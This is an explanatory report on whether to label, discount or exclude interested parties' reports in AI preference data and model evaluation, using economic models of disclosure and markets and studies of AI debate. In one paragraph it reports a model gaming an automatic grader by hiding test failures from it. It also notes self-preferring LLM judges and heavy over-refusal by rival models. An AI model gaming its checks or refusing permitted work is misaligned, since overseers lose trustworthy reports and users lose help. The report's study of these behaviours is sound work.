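# Labeling or Excluding Interested Parties in AI Feedback and Evaluation

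## Who is an interested party, and what can be done with its reports?

Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, depend on outside judgment at two points. During training, evaluators judge which of a model's answers are better, so that the model learns to produce more like them. Around the time of release, evaluators test what the model can do and how it fails. These evaluators are people and companies, but language models now do much of the work too.

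Many sources of feedback and evaluation gain or lose by what they report. Such a source is an interested party, and its stake is whatever it gains or loses. An annotator may want a chatbot to share their politics, and a company that tests its own model also wants to sell it. Money is the familiar kind of stake, but *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) also counts political and ideological conflicts of interest, which financial records would not reveal. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) sorts evaluators by their distance from the developer, with the developer itself as the first party, its contractors as second parties, and outsiders as third parties. Distance is only a rough guide to stakes, because a rival company is a third party but still profits if the developer's model looks bad.

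Whoever receives such a report can exclude it by removing it from the data before anyone uses it. Or they can keep it and label it with who made it and what stake that party has.

### Three kinds of input

Preference data record which of two model answers a person or model judged better. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that developers buy most of these data from companies that hire raters, and that a contract of about $500,000 counts as small. Developers also collect choices from ordinary users. In an interface from Anthropic's early work on Claude, a rater talked with the model, saw two possible replies and marked on an eight-point scale which was better and by how much. Training then used only which reply the rater preferred. Both answers may be wrong, and the chosen one only less so. A rater who wants to promote a cause can therefore bias the data by favoring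 one side in close calls, without ever endorsing a false statement.

A red-team report describes deliberate attempts to make a model fail. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) reported two findings that suited it as a competitor. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused as many as 70% of the questions in tests for invented facts, and they resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) less well than OpenAI's own o3 and o4-mini.

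The third kind of input is a model's assessment of itself or of a closely related model. For the system card of Claude Opus 4.8 (the document that accompanies the model's release), Anthropic gave a near-final draft of its alignment findings to another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic instructed it to look for material misrepresentations and omissions, and let it search much of the company's internal discussion. Mythos Preview wrote that the draft was broadly accurate and candid. It also pointed out that no evaluation tested specifically for gaming of the training process, and Anthropic agreed that better measurements would have been desirable.

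Saying that a model has a stake in its grades assumes nothing about what the model wants. If a model's grades for its own answers feed into its training, the model is setting its own reward. There is also some evidence that models act on how others grade them. Anthropic describes a very rare case in which Opus 4.8 worked under an automatic grader that read only the last 400 kilobytes of the session and sent the model back to work if tests were failing. The model reasoned that the grader was wrong, stopped writing the word "failed", and produced enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of view. A model can also influence an evaluation in ways that labeling its reports would not reveal. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points to Anthropic's statement that it used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested Opus 4.6.

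### From preferences to a reward model

Developers rarely train a chatbot on preference data by hand-checking each choice. They usually fit a reward model, a model that learns from the recorded choices to score any answer, and then use its scores to train the chatbot. The standard method rests on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which gives every item a hidden score and treats each choice as a noisy sign of the difference between two scores. In Lambert's notation, the probability that a judge prefers item *i* to item *j* is

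$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

where *r* is the score. The fraction is the logistic function of the score difference, or σ for short. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only differences matter, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair it minimizes

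$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

which is 0.13 when the chosen answer already leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two. The pairs that contradict the current scores therefore pull on them hardest. Nothing in the formula refers to the person who made the choice. A typical record, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it out, consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response, with no field for the source.

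An LLM judge is a language model that does the rater's job. It receives a user's question, two answers and instructions for comparing them. Under the instructions that Lambert reprints from MT-Bench, an early chat evaluation, the judge must be impartial, ignore the order and length of the answers and the names of the assistants, and finish with a verdict for one side or a tie. Developers use these verdicts to rank models and to supply preference data in place of human choices.

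### A stake is different from a bias

A stake is a fact about a source's position that we can often know before reading its report. Bias is a departure from the truth in a consistent direction across a source's reports, so collecting more of them does not help. Random error has no consistent direction and averages out. Incompetence is the inability to tell a good answer from a bad one. In practice, these occur separately more often than talk of "conflicts of interest" suggests.

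OpenAI's report on its rival Anthropic's models ranked the Claude models above all the OpenAI models in the comparison at following an operator's standing instructions when a user pushes against them. That result was unwelcome for OpenAI, but the test was tilted in Claude's favor, because red-teamers had found the prompts by probing OpenAI's models and OpenAI then reused them on Claude. In one jailbreak scenario, the Claude models matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. A faulty grader is enough to explain those mistakes, though a suspicious reader could attribute them to rivalry.

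Sources with no stake also make errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the examples of a labeler who prefers a longer response because it looks more helpful and one who rewards confidence in a wrong answer. Lambert adds that raters favor flattery and certain kinds of formatting. Removing every interested party from the data would leave all of these biases in it.

Knowing that a judge has a stake in the result is not enough to tell how biased it is. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models graded a set of medical answers that included their own. Every judge ranked its own answer more favorably than the rest of the panel did, but the gap ran from 0.32 to 2.94 on the study's measure of rank bias, so judges with the same stake differed by a factor of about nine. A biased judge also does not necessarily rank its own answers highly. Qwen 3.5 122B inflated its own scores more than any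 judge but one, yet placed its answers above only 30.2% of the competing ones because its answers were much weaker.

Bias and incompetence are harder to separate. A judge that votes for its own wrong answer may be favoring itself, or the question may be too hard for it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a baseline, which is how often the judge votes for a wrong answer to the same question when that answer comes from an equally capable model instead. Only votes for its own wrong answers in excess of that rate count as self-preference, the tendency of a judge to rate its own answers above others of equal quality.

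### Five options

Suppose 100 people each compare an answer from company A with one from company B, and 40 of them work for A. Someone who wants to know which company's answers are better has five ways to deal with those 40 votes.

| Option | What happens to the 40 votes | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude | The analyst drops them | Enough votes from everyone else |
| Pool without labels | They count like the other 60 | Biases that are small or cancel out |
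| Label only | They stay in, with the employer's name beside them | Readers who know how far to discount them |
| Label and model the bias | The analyst estimates how far employees favor A and corrects for it | A reference set: items that people without the stake have also judged |
| Remove the stake | The employees vote without knowing whose answer is whose, or outsiders vote in their place | Control over how the votes come about |

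Suppose the answers are in fact equally good, so outsiders split evenly, and employees favor their own company by one point on the Bradley-Terry scale. That one point is their offset, the estimated amount by which a source favors the side it has a stake in. Employees then choose A 73% of the time. Pooling the votes gives A about 59 out of 100, which a plain Bradley-Terry fit turns into a false lead of 0.37 points. Excluding employees removes the false lead but shrinks the sample, raising the standard error of A's share from about 5 percentage points to 6.5. Whether exclusion is worthwhile depends on how many votes remain and how well the offset is known.

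Pooling reports is the default, often without anyone having chosen it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that the plain Bradley-Terry model treats all evaluators equally. An extension called CrowdBT accounts for carelessness by estimating how often each evaluator agrees with the true ranking. It is less suited to a careful evaluator who takes sides, so the paper instead uses a basic form of labeling and modeling, estimating each evaluator's bias toward a group of items.

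*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) makes an argument of principle for exclusion. It argues that the builders of AI systems cannot credibly evaluate their own products, for the same reasons that companies cannot audit their own accounts and drug firms cannot approve their own drugs. On this view, the evaluator and the evaluated are the same entity, however careful the evaluation is. The paper has a stake in this argument because it offers a method to fill the gap in credible evaluation, but that does not make the argument wrong. The analogies support a narrower rule than a ban on company data. Companies write the accounts that auditors check, and drug firms run many of the trials that regulators review, so the interested party can still supply evidence but cannot make the final judgment.

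Excluding interested parties also requires deciding who counts as one. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses a panel of LLM judges in which no judge scores its own outputs. Judges do score other models from their own family, though, and can still favor them.

*IBIB* (2026) labels its conflict of interest but does not correct for it. Staff of Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses, ranked eleven systems from other companies, several of them competitors. They disclosed their employer, their funding source and their computing bill of $245.99. They kept the test material private and acknowledged that readers therefore cannot check it. The disclosures give readers a reason to doubt the ranking but no way to quantify that doubt.

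The last option is to limit the effect of a stake before anyone writes a report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and take no payment that depends on the outcome, and *Key Institutional Considerations* would have developers pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator. Blinding is easier to arrange, and it leaves the stake in place but tries to keep it from influencing judgments. For the video benchmark *WorldJen* (2026), seven annotators cast 2,696 votes between clips marked only "Video A" and "Video B", with the sides shuffled for each pair. Three outside annotators cast 61.1% of the votes. This kind of blinding works as long as annotators cannot recognize a model by its style.

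### When a stake is a reason to include someone

All of this assumes that there is a true answer from which a biased report departs, but some of the questions that developers ask annotators have no true answer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators can play in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for. OpenAI's researchers took this view in their 2022 work on InstructGPT. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened out applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Annotators may instead supply evidence about some fact, which counts because of what they say. Or they may have the authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how a system should behave, in which case their answers count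 because of who they are.

The value of an interested party's report depends on the role the report plays. Whether a chatbot has given the right dose of a medicine is a matter of fact, and a report from the manufacturer's employee is suspect. Whether it is offensive to repeat certain song lyrics depends, for Coyne, on a community's standards. People the lyrics would offend are part of what the developer is trying to measure, so a survey that excluded them as partisan would get the wrong result. Coyne's example of the authority role is the choice of whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Coyne would leave that choice to the public because it affects the public, so a panel with nothing at stake would have little claim to make it.

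Having a stake can give a party relevant knowledge, even on questions of fact. Coyne cites the view that often only people in a certain situation can foresee how a decision will harm them.

This doesn't mean that the people who care most should get the most votes. In Coyne's account, annotators have authority only if they are a random or representative group and the designers consent to that authority. A campaign that filled the annotator pool with its own members would fail the first condition, however real their stake. A developer has to know who the annotators are to detect such a campaign, and has to know which votes came from a minority to give it its proper weight. Labels are therefore useful for both kinds of question, to discount a source in one case and to make sure it counts in the other.

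Developers are also interested parties. Coyne grants them a legitimate say over matters such as tone, since they own the product and their reputation depends on it. A problem arises when a company presents its annotators as independent but selects and corrects them using its own answer key. The company's preferences then decide the outcome, while the annotators appear to share responsibility for it.

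Coyne proposes splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing annotators for each. A single choice between two answers about a medicine can mix accuracy with tone. An employee of the manufacturer has a conflict of interest when judging accuracy, but judges tone as an ordinary user would. If the employee records only "A is better", labeling them as an interested party cannot separate the two judgments.

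## What does a biased report still tell you?

Suppose an outside laboratory tests a chatbot with prompts that ask for dangerous instructions, and the chatbot fails 40% of the time. The laboratory could run only a small test, so its standard error is 10 percentage points. The developer ran a much larger test of the same kind and reports a failure rate of 20%, with a standard error of 2 points. In a reference set of past cases where outsiders tested the same models, developers' figures were too low by an average of 10 points, which is the offset. The bias varied across developers with a standard deviation of 5 points.

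A reader who knows all this can do better than discard the developer's figure, and much better than take it at face value.

### Weighting a report with a known lean

Each report is a sum:

$$\text{report} = \text{truth} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

The reader does not know this developer's bias, only an estimate of it and how far off that estimate is likely to be. Removing the estimated bias turns the developer's 20% into 30%. The corrected figure can still be wrong because of sampling noise, with variance σ², or because the reader misjudged the bias, with variance τ². If these errors are independent, their variances add, and the figure's weight in an average is

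$$w = \frac{1}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}$$

The laboratory's weight is 1/10² = 0.0100, assuming that it has no bias. The developer's weight is 1/(2² + 5²) = 1/29 = 0.0345. The combined estimate is then

$$\frac{0.0100 \times 40 + 0.0345 \times 30}{0.0100 + 0.0345} = 32.2$$

and its standard error is 1/√0.0445, or 4.7 points. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, use the same rule in an economic model of advice, but without a bias term. In their form, a new signal's share of the weight is the variance of the old belief divided by the sum of the old and new variances. Here that is 100/129, so the developer's corrected figure gets 78% of the weight.

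| Treatment of the developer's report | Figure used | Weight | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude | none | 0 | 40 ± 10 |
| Pool without labels | 20 | 0.25 | 20.8 ± 2.0 |
| Model the bias | 30 | 0.0345 | 32.2 ± 4.7 |

Pooling gives the smallest standard error but the worst estimate. Its ± 2.0 covers only sampling noise, so a reader who trusted it would think a failure rate of 32% very unlikely, even though that is the best estimate after accounting for the developers' record.

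After correction, the biased report still carries as much information as 3.4 more tests of the laboratory's size. A bigger test by the developer would add little, because even unlimited prompts would lower the combined standard error only from 4.7 to 4.5. A record of the developer's past reports could help more. If it cut the uncertainty about the developer's bias from 5 points to 2.5, the combined standard error would drop to 3.0.

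As the bias becomes more uncertain, the estimate moves toward the laboratory's. It is 35.1 ± 7.1 with a τ of 10 points, 38.0 ± 9.0 with 20, and 39.6 ± 9.8 with 50. As τ grows without bound, the developer's weight falls to zero and the estimate approaches 40 ± 10. Excluding the developer's report is therefore a special case of modeling its bias, and it is the right choice for a reader who has no idea how large the bias might be.

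Someone who favors exclusion can reply that τ is also an estimate, and that this developer may be worse than any in the reference set. With the weights above, modeling has a lower average squared error than exclusion unless the assumed bias is wrong by more than 12.4 points. That would happen only if the developer understated its failure rate by more than 22 points or overstated it by more than 2. The margin is wide enough to allow for ordinary optimism, but it does not protect against fabricated results.

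### When the source chooses what to publish

A developer decides which results to publish and knows that readers will draw conclusions from the choice, but the formula treats the developer's bias as fixed. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, a paper in economic theory, sorts most earlier work on strategic communication by whether a source can lie. In one branch, a source can withhold information but cannot falsify it, and in the other, nobody can check what the source says.

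Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied a salesman who can conceal facts about a product or describe them vaguely, but cannot say anything false. The buyer knows that the salesman wants to sell as much as possible. Milgrom proved that the buyer still learns everything relevant, even though the salesman has a motive to hide the product's flaws.

The argument is called unraveling. Suppose five developers have models that fail 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the time. Each has tested its model and can publish the true result or stay silent.

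1. Readers at first assume that a silent developer is average, at 30%. The developers at 10% and 20% gain by publishing.
2. Silence now comes only from developers at 30%, 40% and 50%, so readers raise their estimate for a silent developer to 40%. The developer at 30% publishes.
3. The estimate for silence rises to 45%, and the developer at 40% publishes.
4. Only the developer at 50% is left, and its silence reveals the result.

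In Milgrom's proof, the salesman can always state exactly what he knows, so he will choose a vaguer report only if it leaves the buyer with at least as high an opinion of the product as the exact report would. Vagueness therefore never makes the buyer underestimate the product. It can't make the buyer overestimate it either, because a buyer who understands the salesman's habits is right on average, and there are no underestimates to balance the overestimates.

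Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, describe when a single interested party can be enough to inform a reader. The reader must think strategically and know both the relevant variables and what the party wants. If the reader treats silence as neutral, the process stops at the first step. Hagenbach and Saucet also make skeptical reading a condition of the result, and whether people read that way has to be tested in experiments.

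Milgrom names a harder condition: the buyer must be able to verify not only each fact but also the statement "I have reported everything I know." Suppose instead that each of the five developers has only an even chance of having run the test, and that those who have not run it cannot prove it. If the developers at 40% and 50% stay silent, readers can't tell them from the untested and put a silent developer's failure rate at about 34%. That is better than 40%, so they stay silent, and worse than 30%, so the developer at 30% still publishes and unraveling stops partway. Their silence also hurts some developers who have nothing to hide, since an untested model that would have failed 30% of the time now looks worse than it is.

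*Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) finds that when a source learns in private and has limited room to misreport, the reader becomes maximally skeptical and still learns everything the source discovered. That result does not apply to the example above, where chance decides who has a result, so a source that reports nothing has a believable excuse.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only some of the results. The salesman then reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst result reported. A reader can correct for this too, but the size of the offset depends on how many results there were. If a developer runs 20 equally noisy tests of the same quality and publishes the best 5, their average will be about 1.2 standard deviations too high. If it runs 100 tests and publishes the best 5, the average will be about 2.0 standard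 deviations too high. The developer may never disclose the number of tests, and a reader who does not know it has to use a larger τ.

### Claims that nobody can check

Much of what interested parties say about AI models is closer to opinion than to evidence. Nobody can rerun a rater's impression that one answer was more helpful than another. Crawford and Sobel (1982) analyzed this case in *Strategic Information Transmission*. They found that an informed source who can say anything without penalty conveys only a range in which the truth lies.

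Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the source wants the reader to think it 10 points better than it really is. If the reader subtracted 10 from the source's number, a source who expected this would add 20, a reader who expected that would subtract 20, and so on, so the two could never settle on a precise scale.

A biased source can still report honestly if the report is coarse. If the source can say only "below 30" or "above 30", the reader takes these to mean 15 or 65, the midpoints of 0–30 and 30–100. A source whose product is at exactly 30 would like the reader to believe 40, which is 25 points from both, so it is indifferent between the two reports. A source with a slightly worse product prefers to say "below 30", and one with a slightly better product prefers to say "above 30", so neither gains by lying.

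A report that can't be checked can convey more detail when the source has a smaller stake. If both sides' losses grow with the square of the error, a source who wants to inflate by 2 points can convey at most five distinct grades, and one who wants to inflate by 25 points or more can convey no information.

This limits the correction in the failure-rate example. Removing a 10-point offset works there because the developer's bias comes from past behavior and does not change in response to the correction. A source who learns the rule and can freely change the reported number will adapt.

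### Setting interested parties against each other

Rival AI companies may expose each other, as opposing sides do in court, but Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between interested parties does not always bring out all the relevant information. A sophisticated and well-informed reader may not need competition, and it is not generally sufficient for a reader who is neither. If the parties' interests are opposed enough, though, competition can make up for what the reader lacks.

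Suppose the developer whose model fails 50% of the time says nothing, and a naive reader takes silence to mean 30%. A rival that knows the true figure and would benefit from its release will publish it. When two parties are opposed, any fact that hurts one helps the other, so one of them always has a reason to publish it, and the reader doesn't have to work out why the other stayed silent. This works only if the rival has the evidence or can produce it, and if the parties' interests conflict on the point at issue. Two developers who both want lighter regulation would both keep quiet about a danger common to all their models.

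Vaccari (2022), in *Efficient Communication in Organizations*, assumes that advisers can lie, but that bigger lies take more effort, as when a manager diverts staff to fabricate data. The reader must choose between two actions, and the advisers know which is better. Consulting a single adviser always wastes effort on persuasion. Consulting two in private can work, but not if they coordinate their stories beforehand. Vaccari shows that the only simple arrangement that is both efficient and safe from collusion is to hear two advisers with opposed interests in turn and in public. The first report determines how much the second adviser must prove to overturn it, and in equilibrium both tell the truth. No arrangement achieves this if lying takes no effort.

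AI debate gives a partial test of these ideas. Two language models argue for different answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides between them. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, which may be wrong. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known developments in science and technology. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. Under consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. The pattern fits Milgrom and Roberts's account of poorly informed readers, although the debate group started ten points lower and had more room to improve.

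Models were less dependable judges. In the same experiments, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about Covid and the climate, and found that GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B judged much less accurately when a single consultant argued for the wrong side. Debate was more robust, but GPT-4o's accuracy still depended on the order of the speakers.

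In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked weaker models to decide whether a stronger model's solution to a programming or logic problem was correct. Adding a critic improved the verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarize its objections without checking them. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, verified the solution in 67–82% of its reviewed correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one.

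A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and rebuttals added no measurable improvement. The critic was also free to agree with the solution, so at least in this setting, a competent second opinion helped without any conflict of interest between the two sides. The debaters in all these experiments argued as instructed and had nothing to gain, so the results are better evidence about judges than about how real rivals would behave.

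### Why an adviser who disagrees may look harder

The discussion so far has covered only whether existing evidence would be disclosed. But someone has to run the test first, and a biased source may be more willing to run it.

In Che and Kartik's model, an adviser and a decision-maker both want the right decision but disagree about what the facts are likely to be. Investigating takes effort and may turn up nothing. The adviser can hide a finding but cannot falsify it.

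Suppose the decision-maker expects a model to fail 30% of the time, the adviser expects 50%, and each would give a test result half the weight in updating that estimate. The adviser expects the decision to be 20 points off without a test, but a test would shrink the disagreement to 10 points. If the loss is the square of the error, the adviser expects to gain 400 − 100 = 300 units from persuasion alone. An adviser who already agreed with the decision-maker would gain nothing this way. Reporting no result also hurts the adviser, because the decision-maker suspects that a silent adviser found something unwelcome and moves away from the adviser's view.

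The same disagreement tempts the adviser to hide results. An adviser who expects a high failure rate will hold back some findings that would lower the estimate. If the amount of investigation were fixed, the best adviser would therefore be one who agreed with the decision-maker. But Che and Kartik prove that when advisers choose how hard to work, the decision-maker does better with someone who disagrees at least a little.

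This argument is much weaker when the adviser has a stake in the decision rather than a different opinion. An adviser who merely profits from a high estimate does not expect the evidence to support one, so has no persuasion motive. The adviser still hides unwelcome results, and works harder only to avoid suspicion. In Che and Kartik's numerical example, an adviser with a stake was worse than one without unless the stake was very large, with the adviser's preferred decision differing from the decision-maker's by about twice the standard deviation of the decision-maker's initial uncertainty.

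A stake increases an adviser's effort most when the adviser also believes the evidence will favor their side. Che and Kartik call this adviser a zealot. In AI evaluation, a campaigner who is convinced a model is dangerous will probably search harder for failures than a rival's employee who is paid to find fault but thinks the model is fine. Excluding the campaigner would remove tests that nobody else would run. It would be better to keep the campaigner and ask for every result, including the tests the model passed.

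*Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission* (Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani, 2016) shows that decisions based on a biased expert's advice may be more precise than decisions based on information the decision-maker gathers directly, even if the expert is no more efficient at gathering it.

This does not justify letting the adviser make the decision. In Che and Kartik's model, an adviser who makes the decision investigates less, because they no longer have to persuade anyone. Letting interested parties supply evidence but not judge it, as in auditing and drug regulation, therefore also gives them a reason to investigate.

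### Which conditions do AI reports meet?

Developers who publish test scores come closest to Milgrom's salesman. Everyone knows the company wants its model to look good. If the model and the test are both public, anyone can rerun the test, so publishing a false score is risky. Outsiders can't check a score this way if the test is private or the model is unreleased.

The condition that fails most often is that readers can notice what is missing. A reader of a release document cannot tell how many tests the developer ran, how many versions of the model it tried, or which results it left out. Anthropic tried to fill this gap by having Claude Mythos Preview check the Opus 4.8 system card for omissions, but outsiders then have to trust Anthropic for both the report and the check. A more direct solution would be for developers to announce the full list of tests before running any. Readers would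 then know how many results to expect and could treat each missing result as bad news.

Rivals can report some of what a developer leaves out, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they tested each other's public models. But they cannot publish results that exist only in the developer's files. Rivals and the developer may also share an interest in not alarming the public, so their agreement that there is little cause for alarm is weak evidence.

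Preference data meet almost none of the conditions for unraveling. Nobody can check a vote for answer A over answer B, and the usual record leaves out the voter, so nobody knows the voter's interests. Unraveling also depends on a reader who considers why a source chose to report this and not something else. A reward model doesn't make that inference, so whoever designs the training has to account for it by setting an explicit offset and weight for each kind of source.

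## What do markets with insiders and manipulators show?

Financial markets rely on reports from interested parties. An order to buy an asset is in effect a claim that it is worth more than its price, and the buyer profits if others come to agree. Some traders are insiders, such as a company's managers, who know things the public does not. Others are manipulators, who want to move the price for a reason outside the market. For example, a politician might bet on their own victory to look like the favorite.

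In an anonymous market these orders arrive without labels, like votes in a typical set of preference data. Regulators can leave the orders unlabeled, ban insiders from trading, or make them disclose their trades. These options correspond closely to pooling, excluding and labeling, and economists have studied all three.

### One trade under three rules

Milgrom, who analyzed the salesman, also worked with Glosten on a 1985 model of how a dealer sets prices. The dealer quotes an ask, the price at which anyone can buy, and a bid, the price at which anyone can sell. Some traders know what the asset is worth. The rest trade for other reasons, such as needing cash, and are as likely to buy as to sell. The dealer cannot tell the two groups apart. Competition from other dealers pushes the expected profit on each trade to zero, so the ask equals the asset's expected value given that someone wants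 to buy it.

Suppose the asset will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100, with equal odds, and 30% of traders know which. If it is worth 100, all of the insiders buy and so do half of the others, so 30% + 35% = 65% of orders are purchases. If it is worth 0, the only buyers are uninformed, and purchases make up 35% of orders. By Bayes' rule,

$$\Pr(100 \mid \text{buy}) = \frac{0.65 \times 0.5}{0.65 \times 0.5 + 0.35 \times 0.5} = 0.65$$

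The ask is therefore 65 and, by the same reasoning for sales, the bid is 35. Lovo's *Market Microstructure* gives a general formula that allows for insiders who are sometimes wrong. If insiders were right only 80% of the time, the ask would fall to 59 and the bid would rise to 41.

At these prices the dealer breaks even. Of every 100 purchases, 30 come from insiders, who pay 65 for something worth 100, so the dealer loses 35 on each, or 1,050 in total. The other 70 come from people who pay 65 for something worth 50 on average, so the dealer earns an average of 15 on each, which also totals 1,050. To set these prices, the dealer needs to know the share of insiders but doesn't have to identify them.

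The dealer also learns from each order and adjusts the next quotes accordingly. Once purchases outnumber sales by five, the asset's expected value is about 96. If the asset is actually worth 100, reaching that five-purchase lead takes about 17 trades on average.

If a regulator bars the insiders, only uninformed traders remain, so the dealer keeps buying and selling at 50 however many orders arrive. If the regulator instead makes insiders identify themselves to the dealer, a single purchase by one of them moves the price to 100.

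| Rule | Price for an uninformed buyer | Price after an insider's order to buy | Insider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous trading | 65 | 65 | 35 |
| Ban on insiders | 50 | 50, because the order never arrives | 0 |
| Insiders identify themselves first | 50 | 100 | 0 |

When the insider is identified, uninformed traders no longer pay 15 extra, and the dealer learns the truth at once if the insider trades. But an insider who has to pay 100 for an asset worth 100 has no reason to place the order. If they stay away, the price remains at 50, as under a ban. A label can therefore discourage the report it was supposed to help interpret. This is less of a problem with annotators on a fixed fee, because they earn it whether or not the developer discounts their votes.

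Pooling looks better over a long series of trades than in a single one. If 60% of traders were insiders, the dealer would first quote a bid of 20 and an ask of 80, which would be expensive for everyone else. But the dealer would also learn the value sooner and could then narrow the gap. In *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity*, Roşu (2022) studied an asset whose value keeps changing and found that these effects cancel out in the long run, so the share of insiders does not affect the gap between bid and ask.

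### Why insiders need other people's noise

Glosten and Milgrom's insiders trade one unit at a time. Kyle (1985) considered a single insider who chooses how much to trade. Other traders place random orders, known as noise, and the dealers see only the total of these and the insider's order. A large purchase would raise the price the insider pays, so the insider buys less than they otherwise would.

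Let *v* be the asset's true value, *w* the value that dealers expect, and σ the standard deviation of the true value around it. Let *m* be the noise traders' total order, with standard deviation σ<sub>m</sub>. In equilibrium the insider's order *x* and the price *p* are

$$x = \frac{\sigma_m}{\sigma}(v - w) \qquad\qquad p = w + \frac{\sigma}{2\sigma_m}(x + m)$$

and the insider's average profit is σσ<sub>m</sub>/2.

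Suppose σ = 10 and σ<sub>m</sub> = 100 shares. An insider who knows that the asset is worth 10 more than dealers expect buys 100 shares, which raises the price by 5, and the average profit is 500. If noise doubles to 200 shares, an order of a given size moves the price half as far, so the insider buys 200 shares. The price still rises by 5, but the average profit doubles to 1,000.

In both cases the price removes half of the original variance in the asset's value. More noise makes inside knowledge more valuable, but it doesn't make the price less accurate, because the insider trades more to match the noise.

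### How a manipulator can improve a price

A prediction market lets people bet on events such as elections, and its price serves as a forecast. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) adds a manipulator to a Kyle-type model of such a market. The manipulator has a target price and suffers a loss that grows with the square of the gap between the target and the actual price. The other traders do not know the exact target.

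In this model the average target has no effect on prices. If everyone expects the manipulator to buy 50 shares, dealers subtract 50 from the total order before setting the price. This is the same correction as adding 10 points to the reported failure rate of a developer whose figures are usually 10 points too low.

The part of the manipulator's order that nobody could predict remains. It is unrelated to the asset's value, so to the other traders it is more noise. Suppose it has a standard deviation of 173 shares and the ordinary noise has one of 100. Variances add, so the total noise has a standard deviation of 200. By Kyle's formula, the profit from knowing the asset's value rises from 500 to 1,000.

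If an insider was already trading, that extra profit is a windfall and the price is no more accurate than before. But suppose nobody knows the value yet, and finding it out costs 700. Without the manipulator, the research would earn only 500, so nobody does it and the price contains no information. With the manipulator, the research earns 1,000 on average, of which the manipulator loses 750 and the noise traders lose 250. Someone therefore does the research, and the resulting trades remove half of the variance. This example simplifies the model by treating the manipulator's order as a random number, but the incentive to do research is the one that Hanson and Oprea describe.

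Their result goes beyond the weighting formula for biased reports, in which uncertainty about a source's bias only lowers the report's weight. In a market, the same uncertainty can also make it profitable for someone to find the truth.

This happens only if traders expect a manipulator, somebody can discover the truth at a reasonable cost, and the manipulator is willing to lose money. Hanson and Oprea's 2004 draft had the bolder title *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy*. The published title says only that a manipulator "can aid" accuracy, which is a fairer summary of the result.

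### Experiments with manipulators

Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) tested manipulation in a laboratory market where participants traded an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half the traders were told one of the two wrong amounts and half were told the other, so together they had enough information to identify the right one. Some traders also earned a bonus that rose with the median price. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, report that the manipulation failed because the other traders allowed for it. Those traders knew that the bonus rewarded higher prices, so the experiment tested whether traders can correct for a predictable bias and provides weaker evidence about an uncertain one.

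A decision-maker who watches the price might still fall for a manipulation that traders see through. *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (Oprea, Porter and colleagues, 2008) tested this by adding observers who could see prices but not trade. The asset was worth 0 or 100, and each trader had a private clue that was right two times out of three. Observers earned money for guessing the value correctly. In some sessions, certain traders earned a bonus for each observer who guessed a particular value, chosen by the experimenters without regard to the truth. These traders tried to move prices, but the experimenters found no evidence that observers' guesses got worse.

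The manipulators in both experiments paid for their own bad trades. Deck and colleagues removed that cost by paying a manipulator only according to how much money outside forecasters put on the wrong outcome. The manipulator knew the asset's true value and had 1,200 units of money, a third of all the money in the market. The eight ordinary traders had 300 units each.

Without manipulators, the average price had a correlation of 0.69 with the best possible estimate from all the traders' clues combined. The correlation was still 0.59 when the ordinary traders had more money, but it fell to 0.02 in the sessions with manipulators, so those prices were worthless as a forecast. Offers that nobody had yet accepted remained informative. Deck and colleagues ran only one session of each kind and deliberately favored the manipulator, so the result shows that a market can break down but is little evidence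 of how often one would.

#### When people stop trusting the price

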